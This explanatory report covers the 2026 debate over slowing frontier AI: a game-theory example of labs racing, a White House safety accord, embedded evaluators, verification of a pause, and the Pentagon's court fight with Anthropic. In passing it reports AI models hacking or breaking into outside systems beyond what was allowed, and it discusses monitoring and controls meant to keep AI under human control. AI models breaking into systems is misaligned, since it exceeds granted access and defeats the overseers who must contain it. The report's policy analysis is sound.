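Financial markets also make a slowdown more expensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that in July roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A slowdown could hurt millions of people who own shares through a pension fund and never decided to bet on AI.

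### Why two labs race when both would rather not

A simple example with invented numbers shows why competition can push companies into a risk that none of them wants. Two labs share a market worth 100, and each can race or hold back. If they make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if neither races, 6% if one does and 10% if both do. Each lab counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, which is more than its whole business, because its staff also value their own lives.

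Each lab's payoff is its share of the market minus the expected loss from a catastrophe. For example, if both hold back, each gets 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 48.

| Illustration with invented numbers | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A gets 48, B gets 48 | A gets 14, B gets 74 |
| Lab A races | A gets 74, B gets 14 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

If Lab A expects Lab B to hold back, A can get 74 by racing or 48 by holding back, so it races. If A expects B to race, it can get 40 by racing or 14 by holding back, so it still races. B reasons the same way. Both end up with 40, although each would have got 48 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios applied to the labs.

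A lab that races gains 30 in market share whatever its rival does, but adds four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. It would hold back on its own only if it counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 750 (30/0.04). No court or insurer could make it bear that much, since even the winner's business is worth only 80. If both labs race, the risk rises by eight points, but together they earn no more than if both had held back. If the rest of the world would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, that extra risk gives it an expected loss of 800.

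An enforced agreement can change the result. Racing leaves a lab 26 better off after accounting for the added risk to itself, so a penalty above 26 would stop it if inspectors caught every breach. If they caught only one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 104, which is more than the lab is worth. Fines alone may therefore be unable to enforce an agreement that labs can break in secret.

The example does not prove that a slowdown is right. Someone who thinks catastrophe is practically impossible would set all the risks to zero. Each lab would then get 50 whether both raced or both held back, and a slowdown would protect nobody while delaying whatever good AI can do. Anthropic's case for racing is that a careful lab in the lead makes catastrophe less likely. If so, a careful lab that held back alone could raise the danger as well as lose money.

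Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can avoid a race if each holds back for as long as its rival does and starts racing if the rival cheats. Rivals in many industries keep to informal understandings like this. The arrangement fails if the first lab to achieve full self-improvement gains a lead that nobody can ever make up, because its rivals would have no later chance to punish it.

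The labs don't always behave as coldly as the players in the example. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic also said they were pausing some evaluations while they improved monitoring, as Huamani reports. Neither waited for its rivals to agree. But a short pause after an embarrassing accident does a company much less harm than falling behind for a year, and both companies clearly needed to repair their test environments before using them again.

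### What the lab employees asked for in July

The employees' letter of 28 July was an attempt to get out of this dilemma. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The organizers later counted 1,171, and by the next day the total had passed 1,200.

The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in the words of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world had no technical or political means of slowing all of them at once. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

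Many of the signatories described as employees run the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore less of a staff revolt than its description suggests. That makes it better evidence that the companies might agree to something, because senior people at the main rivals signed the same account of the problem, including the admission that no company would want to slow down alone.

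John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote next to his signature that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. They could do some of this themselves, for example by agreeing on what to measure. But an agreement to hold back products might break American antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to limit what they supply, so the companies might need the government's permission even if all of them were willing. They would certainly need its help to bring in foreign rivals.

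### What six companies promised on 29 September

Nineteen days after Michael recommended industry cooperation, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House that looks much like what he recommended. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It was also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

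The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Monitoring each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats, and making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls.
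4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks organize their risk controls in a similar way. The people who make the loans watch the risk, other staff check on them, and auditors report directly to the board, bypassing managers. The arrangement is meant for cases in which someone notices a problem and a manager doesn't want to hear about it. The New York Times described such a case on the day of the signing. According to Basu's summary of the report, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that had received those warnings directly might have acted sooner.

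The accord is weak in other respects. It is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also said AI companies should police themselves. The companies did not specify a level of danger at which they would have to stop training a model, or a penalty for ignoring an auditor. Each company picks its own auditor, so auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient.

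The accord also doesn't address the pace of AI development. By mid-September Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had rejected it, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava based partly on Politico. Zuckerberg still signed the accord two weeks later, which suggests that everyone present understood it as a promise about controls, not speed.

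Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which Basu takes to mean that he considers the job done. The text is compatible with either view, because the signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could at least use those meetings to discuss more demanding measures.

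### Outside assessors and the argument over capability limits

Anthropic and OpenAI soon went further on outside assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

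Assessors inside a company can see unreleased models and internal records that customers and insurers can't. METR's measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic depended on this kind of access. But assessors can't order a company to do anything.

METR now has people or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements could be more useful for pacing AI development than for safety reports. If the two companies promised each other to limit their training, METR would be well placed to check that both were keeping the promise, without revealing either company's secrets to the other. Neither company has given METR that job.

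On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which an assessor could check. The Next Web described the plan in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". Labs could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

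Limits of this kind need a measurement that rival companies trust. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and pretraining is largely an effort to reduce it.

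Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at carrying out tasks without making it any better at predicting text. A lab at its limit could therefore keep making its model more capable without exceeding the limit.

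Kaplan's objection is serious, especially as Coxon's last post was about a "superintelligent RL run". A limit that encouraged more of that training could make things worse. A mixture of measures, including the length of task a model can complete without help, would be harder to game but also harder to agree on. Even with a perfect measure, someone would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and a company that wants to release its model should not be the only judge.

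Even so, the exchange went beyond the September accord. Two direct rivals were publicly discussing a limit on capability, and one had published numbers the other could use.

### The 30-day review and the controls on Anthropic's models

Michael had supported one form of engagement with government before Coxon's post. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to a model for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

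Two days later, Michael explained how the review might help, speaking at the Washington Post event where he urged AI companies to guard against their models being weaponized. He said officials could use the 30 days to look for weaknesses the model might expose across the country, for example in electricity grids or public hospitals. Stassis reports that he gave OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" credit for agreeing to the review. If a new model can find thousands of software flaws, defenders can use the month to find and fix some of them before attackers have the same tool.

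The review covers misuse of models after release. Coxon worried mainly about the period before release, when a company uses its best models to develop stronger ones. OpenAI's July break-in involved an unreleased model, so even a perfect review 30 days before release would have come too late to stop it. To cover that danger, the government would need access during training, or at least whenever a company starts using a new model for its own research.

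Participation is also voluntary, consistent with the opening of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which reads "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the major AI companies met officials at the White House in early August to end confusion over the detailed rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework around then and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Because the detailed rules are not public, outsiders can't tell what, if anything, happens when a model does badly.

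The government had meanwhile used much harsher means. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable and Mythos, citing undefined national security concerns. Goldstein describes the order in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic withdrew both models from public use entirely until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, a legal analysis publication, called the result a licensing system in practice, though the June order states that it does not create one.

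These controls show that Washington can stop the sale of a leading model within days. In the example of the two labs, it can impose a penalty well above 26. But a penalty changes a company's behavior only if the company knows what triggers it, and the Commerce Department didn't explain what Anthropic had done wrong. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its supply-chain-risk designation, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether safety was the only motive for the controls. A ban on foreign users also doesn't by itself stop a company from training the next model.

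Michael has also threatened to use export controls, so his "engagement with the government" can mean more than friendly meetings, although the administration still describes its policy as friendly engagement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing on 29 September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

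### What "super intelligence" means in Trump's order

Trump signed a second document that day, an executive order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It changes only the government's name for the technology. Federal agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt and that the rest of the order applies only as far as the law allows.

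The order defines SI as federal law already defines AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set, so it includes spam filters. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress.

Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

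The change makes it easier to misread official statements. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond today's AI, but a Pentagon office that adopts the government's term may mean a chatbot that drafts memos. An official with "super intelligence" in their title may not work on, or even believe in, the systems Coxon warned about. Michael's seat on Trump's "super intelligence" task force doesn't show what he thinks of them either. The accord can be misread in the same way, since its signatories promised to control the frontier models they already make. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law banning "superintelligence", which would need a precise definition if much of the government used the word for ordinary software.

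### What Coxon, Sanders and other politicians want

Coxon suggested the temporary ban on making models more capable, though only as a possibility. The next day, Sanders announced that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Taken literally, a pause on all AI development would stop much more than the ban Coxon suggested, which would still let companies improve safety and sell their existing models.

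Other politicians were alarmed but wanted different things. Ted Cruz's "scary as hell" remark expressed fear but proposed no remedy. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, asked Congress in mid-September to pass AI legislation without delay. According to Népszava, the rules under discussion would set up new reviews and keep human judgment at the center of decisions by autonomous systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, said a runaway AI that breaks into other systems threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organization. He said the Pentagon had avoided its responsibility to assess such risks, although it could do so very effectively.

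Of the two British proposals, the international treaty on superintelligence is closer to what the lab employees had asked for. The ban on "out-of-control" models would be hard to enforce, because nobody sets out to build one and developers may not know that they have until it is too late. To work, the ban would have to apply to something observable in advance, such as the size of a training run or a failed safety test.

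Trump took the Pentagon's side. Népszava reports that he considers the fears unfounded because he believes people will keep control of advanced AI. Unlike Michael, Trump answered Coxon's argument, but Népszava doesn't report any evidence for his answer. If METR is right that today's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, people's control over them now is poor evidence that people will be able to control stronger ones.

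### China and the charge of unilateral disarmament

The Pentagon argues against slowing down mainly by pointing to its rivals. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, called AI a race the United States can't afford to lose. The Pentagon's top AI officer said of the calls for a slowdown that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

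This is a good objection to a pause by one company or one country. Anthropic made much the same point in June, in a passage that *What's Happening Now* quotes. It wrote that a single lab could pause immediately, but "it would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider discussion. In the example, a lab that holds back alone drops from 40 to 14, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 10% to 6%.

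The objection that a pause is unilateral disarmament doesn't apply to one that rivals join and can check, because both sides would give up the same thing, as in an arms treaty. The lab employees asked for an international effort, and Hassabis had said he was open to a pause if it applied to everyone. Coxon's position is harder to classify because a pacing agreement between American labs involves several companies but only one country. It would remove OpenAI's reason to fear Anthropic, but not either company's reason to fear China. The Pentagon's reply therefore has force against that part of his proposal, but much less against a global ban.

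The risk that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States depends on how far ahead the United States is. If American labs led by eight months and paused for six while Chinese labs continued at the same speed, the American labs would still be two months ahead and could have used the pause for safety work. But the lead may be hard to measure, and Chinese companies could speed up by copying published methods or using American models. Goldstein thinks the American advantage may not last, because it rests mainly on better access to computing power, which China is determined to match. Axios reported in July that models with freely downloadable weights were closing the gap. No government can recall those models once they are released.

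"Disarmament" is also a loose description, because a limit on training stronger models would leave the military with all the AI it has. Michael measures progress by getting AI onto every desktop, and the Pentagon's recent gains by that measure have come from giving people existing models. According to Graham, GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week in September. The armed forces could spend years learning to use present systems well. They would lose only if a rival's next generation of models gave it a decisive military advantage in the meantime, which is possible and seems to be what Meink fears.

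People who think AI might escape human control also answer that winning the race is worth something only if the winner can control what it has built. If nobody can yet align a superintelligence, a Chinese one and an American one might be equally dangerous to Americans. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the July letter, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The argument about China therefore depends partly on the argument about alignment, since officials who expect AI to stay obedient will find none of this persuasive and will see the danger as China getting the better weapon.

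### Why a pause is hard to verify

A pause can avoid the charge of unilateral disarmament only if each side can check on the others. Anthropic explained the difficulty on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, a report on how AI might design its own successors. The company thought a slowdown would probably be good if it could work, but well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and each confirm that the others had stopped.

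Its precedent was nuclear arms control, in particular the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But it warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A silo has one purpose, stays in place and is visible in satellite photographs. The chips that train a model can also run a shopping website or answer customers' questions, so finding a building full of them doesn't prove that anyone is training a model there. A side that cheated could also gain more than it would from a few hidden missiles, because it might come out of the pause with a lead that nobody could overtake. Nuclear inspections also took decades to develop, and Anthropic thought there was far less time.

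Chips are still the most promising thing to count. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates the business. Inspectors could look for missing chips by comparing the makers' sales records with the chips in declared data centers. A large data center also needs a lot of electricity and cooling, which is hard to hide completely. Knowing what the chips are doing is harder, because it would probably take monitoring equipment inside the data center or on the chips themselves, and companies and governments would worry that it could leak their secrets.

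Goldstein thinks a pause cannot be enforced without monitoring the chip supply chain. He writes that total computing power from AI chips has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, meaning it has more than quadrupled each year. If governments stopped training for a year but let chip factories keep adding computing power at that rate, companies would end the pause with over four times as much as they started with. The first training runs afterwards could produce the sudden jump in capability that a slowdown is meant to avoid. To prevent this, a pause would also have to limit the growth in computing power, or end in stages.

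Goldstein's main complaint is that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China, without which a global pause can't work. He thinks Beijing has shown some interest in safeguards, but largely as a way to reduce the American advantage. That would make China a difficult partner but not necessarily an impossible one, since countries have signed arms treaties for selfish reasons before. Some critics also doubted Anthropic's sincerity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic could safely call for an agreement if it expected none to be reached. But its chief executive then signed the employees' letter, and its chief science officer published figures that rivals could use to set a limit. These are small steps in the right direction, and they suggest the company may not have been bluffing.

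An agreement among American labs would be much easier to check than a global one. The labs are subject to the same courts, two of them already have METR on the premises, and the government has shown that it can take a model off the market. The agreement would leave China out, but companies and inspectors could use it to learn which measurements and inspections work before negotiating them with Beijing.

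## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its bearing on Michael's remarks

When Emil Michael dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning, he had been in a dispute with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, for months. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, written the memo behind its supply-chain-risk designation, and given written testimony against the company in court. Coxon had no part in this. He was still at OpenAI when the talks failed in March 2026 and joined Anthropic about two months later.

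### Two limits on Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon received Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025 and signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million that July. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. Both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what military users typed.

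In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued about the two by email from 4 December to 4 March and exchanged draft contract language. Lin describes the private talks as respectful throughout.

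On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

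In a social media post the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### The best case for each side

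The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces act within the law. As an example, Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a software company to answer a call. Even without a call, officers might hesitate if they weren't sure what counted as autonomous warfare under the contract.

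Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

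Anthropic argues that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. The government can already buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers, but nobody has enough analysts to read everything available about millions of people. An AI system could combine that data into a profile of each person. Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic's limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing military expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

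The two sides disagreed less in practice than in public. Fox News reported that a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting limits on these uses, except that a supplier would have set them. Congress could meet both sides' main concerns by writing the limits into law, since elected politicians would then be the ones setting them.

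Until that happens, how well "all lawful purposes" protects people depends on how well someone checks that the uses are lawful. Anthropic can't check, because it can't see how the military uses Claude. That leaves most of the work to the Pentagon's own lawyers, inspectors and AI staff. Michael's AI office has reportedly lost many of its staff, which makes it harder to rely on internal checks alone, though it doesn't show that anyone has used AI unlawfully. Michael's job is to spread AI quickly, so he also has a reason to keep those checks from slowing that work.

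### Michael's memo and his email

On 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying it. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its limits. The Pentagon would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

He gave four reasons why an ordinary contract dispute had become a threat to national security: Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond those in the law, it had asked for a role in approving operations, it had been hostile in the press, and one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The request for an approval role turned out to be the suggested phone call about exceptions. The executive had raised the question with another contractor and did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei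 had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

During the lawsuit, the government backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in real time. Anthropic's executives testified that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using it. On 17 March Michael still told the court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation, but in his next statement, a week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

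Michael sent Amodei new contract language on the morning of 4 March, two days after writing the memo and one day after Hegseth signed the designation. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. His message is hard to reconcile with his view that Anthropic was a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. Even if he was still trying to remove the threat by getting better terms, as a defender could say, those terms would not have stopped a supplier willing to tamper secretly with its own product, which is the danger the government later relied on.

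### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
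| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Status on 10 September | Judge Lin had ruled it unlawful | In force while the court considered the case |
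| Status after 25 September | Unlawful under Lin's ruling | Upheld by two judges to one |

Anthropic had to bring its challenge under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier excluded under the law has 60 days to petition that court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

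Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She relied largely on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason its risk level had risen. Anthropic's limits had been in its contracts for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public.

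She also found that the designation didn't fit the 2010 law. Congress was worried about enemies secretly planting faulty or malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its distrust of the company was the only difference. Lin thought that if distrust were enough, the Pentagon could designate any supplier it found difficult.

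The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while he was still negotiating with the company he was assessing. Although he testified that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization in 2025, nobody had changed the rule. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he named none. The most obvious was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

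Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, a freedom nobody had disputed. In practice, that was most of what the Pentagon needed if it only wanted to stop using Claude.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. They weighed the harm of waiting and did not decide who was right. They wrote that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. But they called Anthropic's challenges substantial and sped up the case. Blanche called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness" and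 described it as a stay, although the court had refused to grant one.

Anthropic had told Lin that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026, which does not sound contained. The two courts were reviewing measures of different scope. Hegseth's post barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, and the government later admitted that no law allowed this. The designation before the D.C. Circuit covered only contractors' work for the Pentagon, and Amodei had said that it would leave the vast majority of customers unaffected.

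At the May hearing, the two judges appointed by Trump, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, stressed how unpredictable AI is. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They formed the majority in the court's final judgment on 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Fifteen outside individuals or groups had filed briefs for Anthropic, including retired senior officers and a former defense secretary, Leon Panetta. Only Thayer had filed one for the Pentagon.

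The outcome depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts by foreign states and other bad actors. Katsas disagreed, writing that it means only to arrange, operate or control something skillfully, whatever the motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) quotes his view that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because it reasonably feared that the company might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's explanation of that fear.

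Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a supplier becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, fears that the Pentagon could now use the law to force better terms out of any supplier.

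Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better, because "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" both describe hostile acts. The majority can answer that Congress could have attached "maliciously" to every item but attached it to only one. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

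The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. The title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the refused contract terms rather than to speech. That contradicts Lin's view of the motive, although she was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the angriest language and the widest bans. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws and orders.

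On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

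### What Michael said about the dispute on 10 September

Michael spoke two weeks after Lin's ruling and two weeks before the D.C. Circuit's. Claims Journal reported that he insisted Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because no court had issued a preliminary injunction. His claim was true of the designation under the 2018 law, which had stayed in force since March, but not of the other designation, which Lin had blocked in March and then ruled unlawful. The remaining designation didn't prove that Anthropic was dangerous, because the D.C. Circuit had so far decided only that it could stay in place during the case.

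Michael accused Anthropic of having "forum-shopped" by suing in liberal Northern California. Anthropic did choose that court, but it is based in San Francisco, and it also filed in Washington the same day, as the 2018 law required. Michael himself preferred the Washington court. He called the case there "more important" and the court "more of a national security-oriented forum", and his confidence in it proved justified.

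Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and would move the rest by the end of September. Work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military AI system, had moved months earlier. The Pentagon was behind its original timetable. Trump's six-month deadline had passed on 27 August, and the 180-day deadline in a Pentagon memo of 5 March had passed on 1 September. Lin's injunction may explain some of the delay. On 25 September, five days before Michael's new deadline, Huamani said the removal of Claude was still under way.

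Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that Anthropic was back on good terms with the administration after a "kerfuffle". His department had forced the company to withdraw two models in June. Michael replied that he was glad Anthropic had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government", but that the Pentagon had different needs and had to be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

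The line between the Pentagon and the rest of the government is less clear than Michael suggested. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications and protects government networks, is part of the Pentagon. It began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the designation, according to news reports that Lin cites. Lin wrote in August that the government was still discussing further work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, and that its lawyers had offered no evidence to explain why.

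One possible explanation is that security specialists can use Mythos to look for software flaws without coming near either of Anthropic's limits, and they can check what it finds. A commander who depends on Claude during a battle is in a much weaker position if it refuses a task. That difference would justify keeping Claude out of some systems, but it is harder to reconcile with treating the company as a potential saboteur.

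### Whether the dispute discredits Michael's reply to Coxon

Michael had obvious reasons to want Anthropic to look bad. He had committed himself to the claim that it couldn't be trusted, one judge had called the case against it baseless, and another ruling was due. But Coxon had also criticized Anthropic, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. An official who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have quoted him. In his published remarks, Michael instead dismissed a damaging charge against his opponent.

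The dispute could have influenced Michael in a less direct way. If people accept Coxon's view of AI's dangers, they may be more willing to let developers restrict how customers use it, as Anthropic had tried to do with the Pentagon. Michael therefore had a reason to dislike the warning even though Coxon was criticizing Anthropic. His job of spreading AI through the armed forces gave him a stronger reason, which he would have had even without the dispute.

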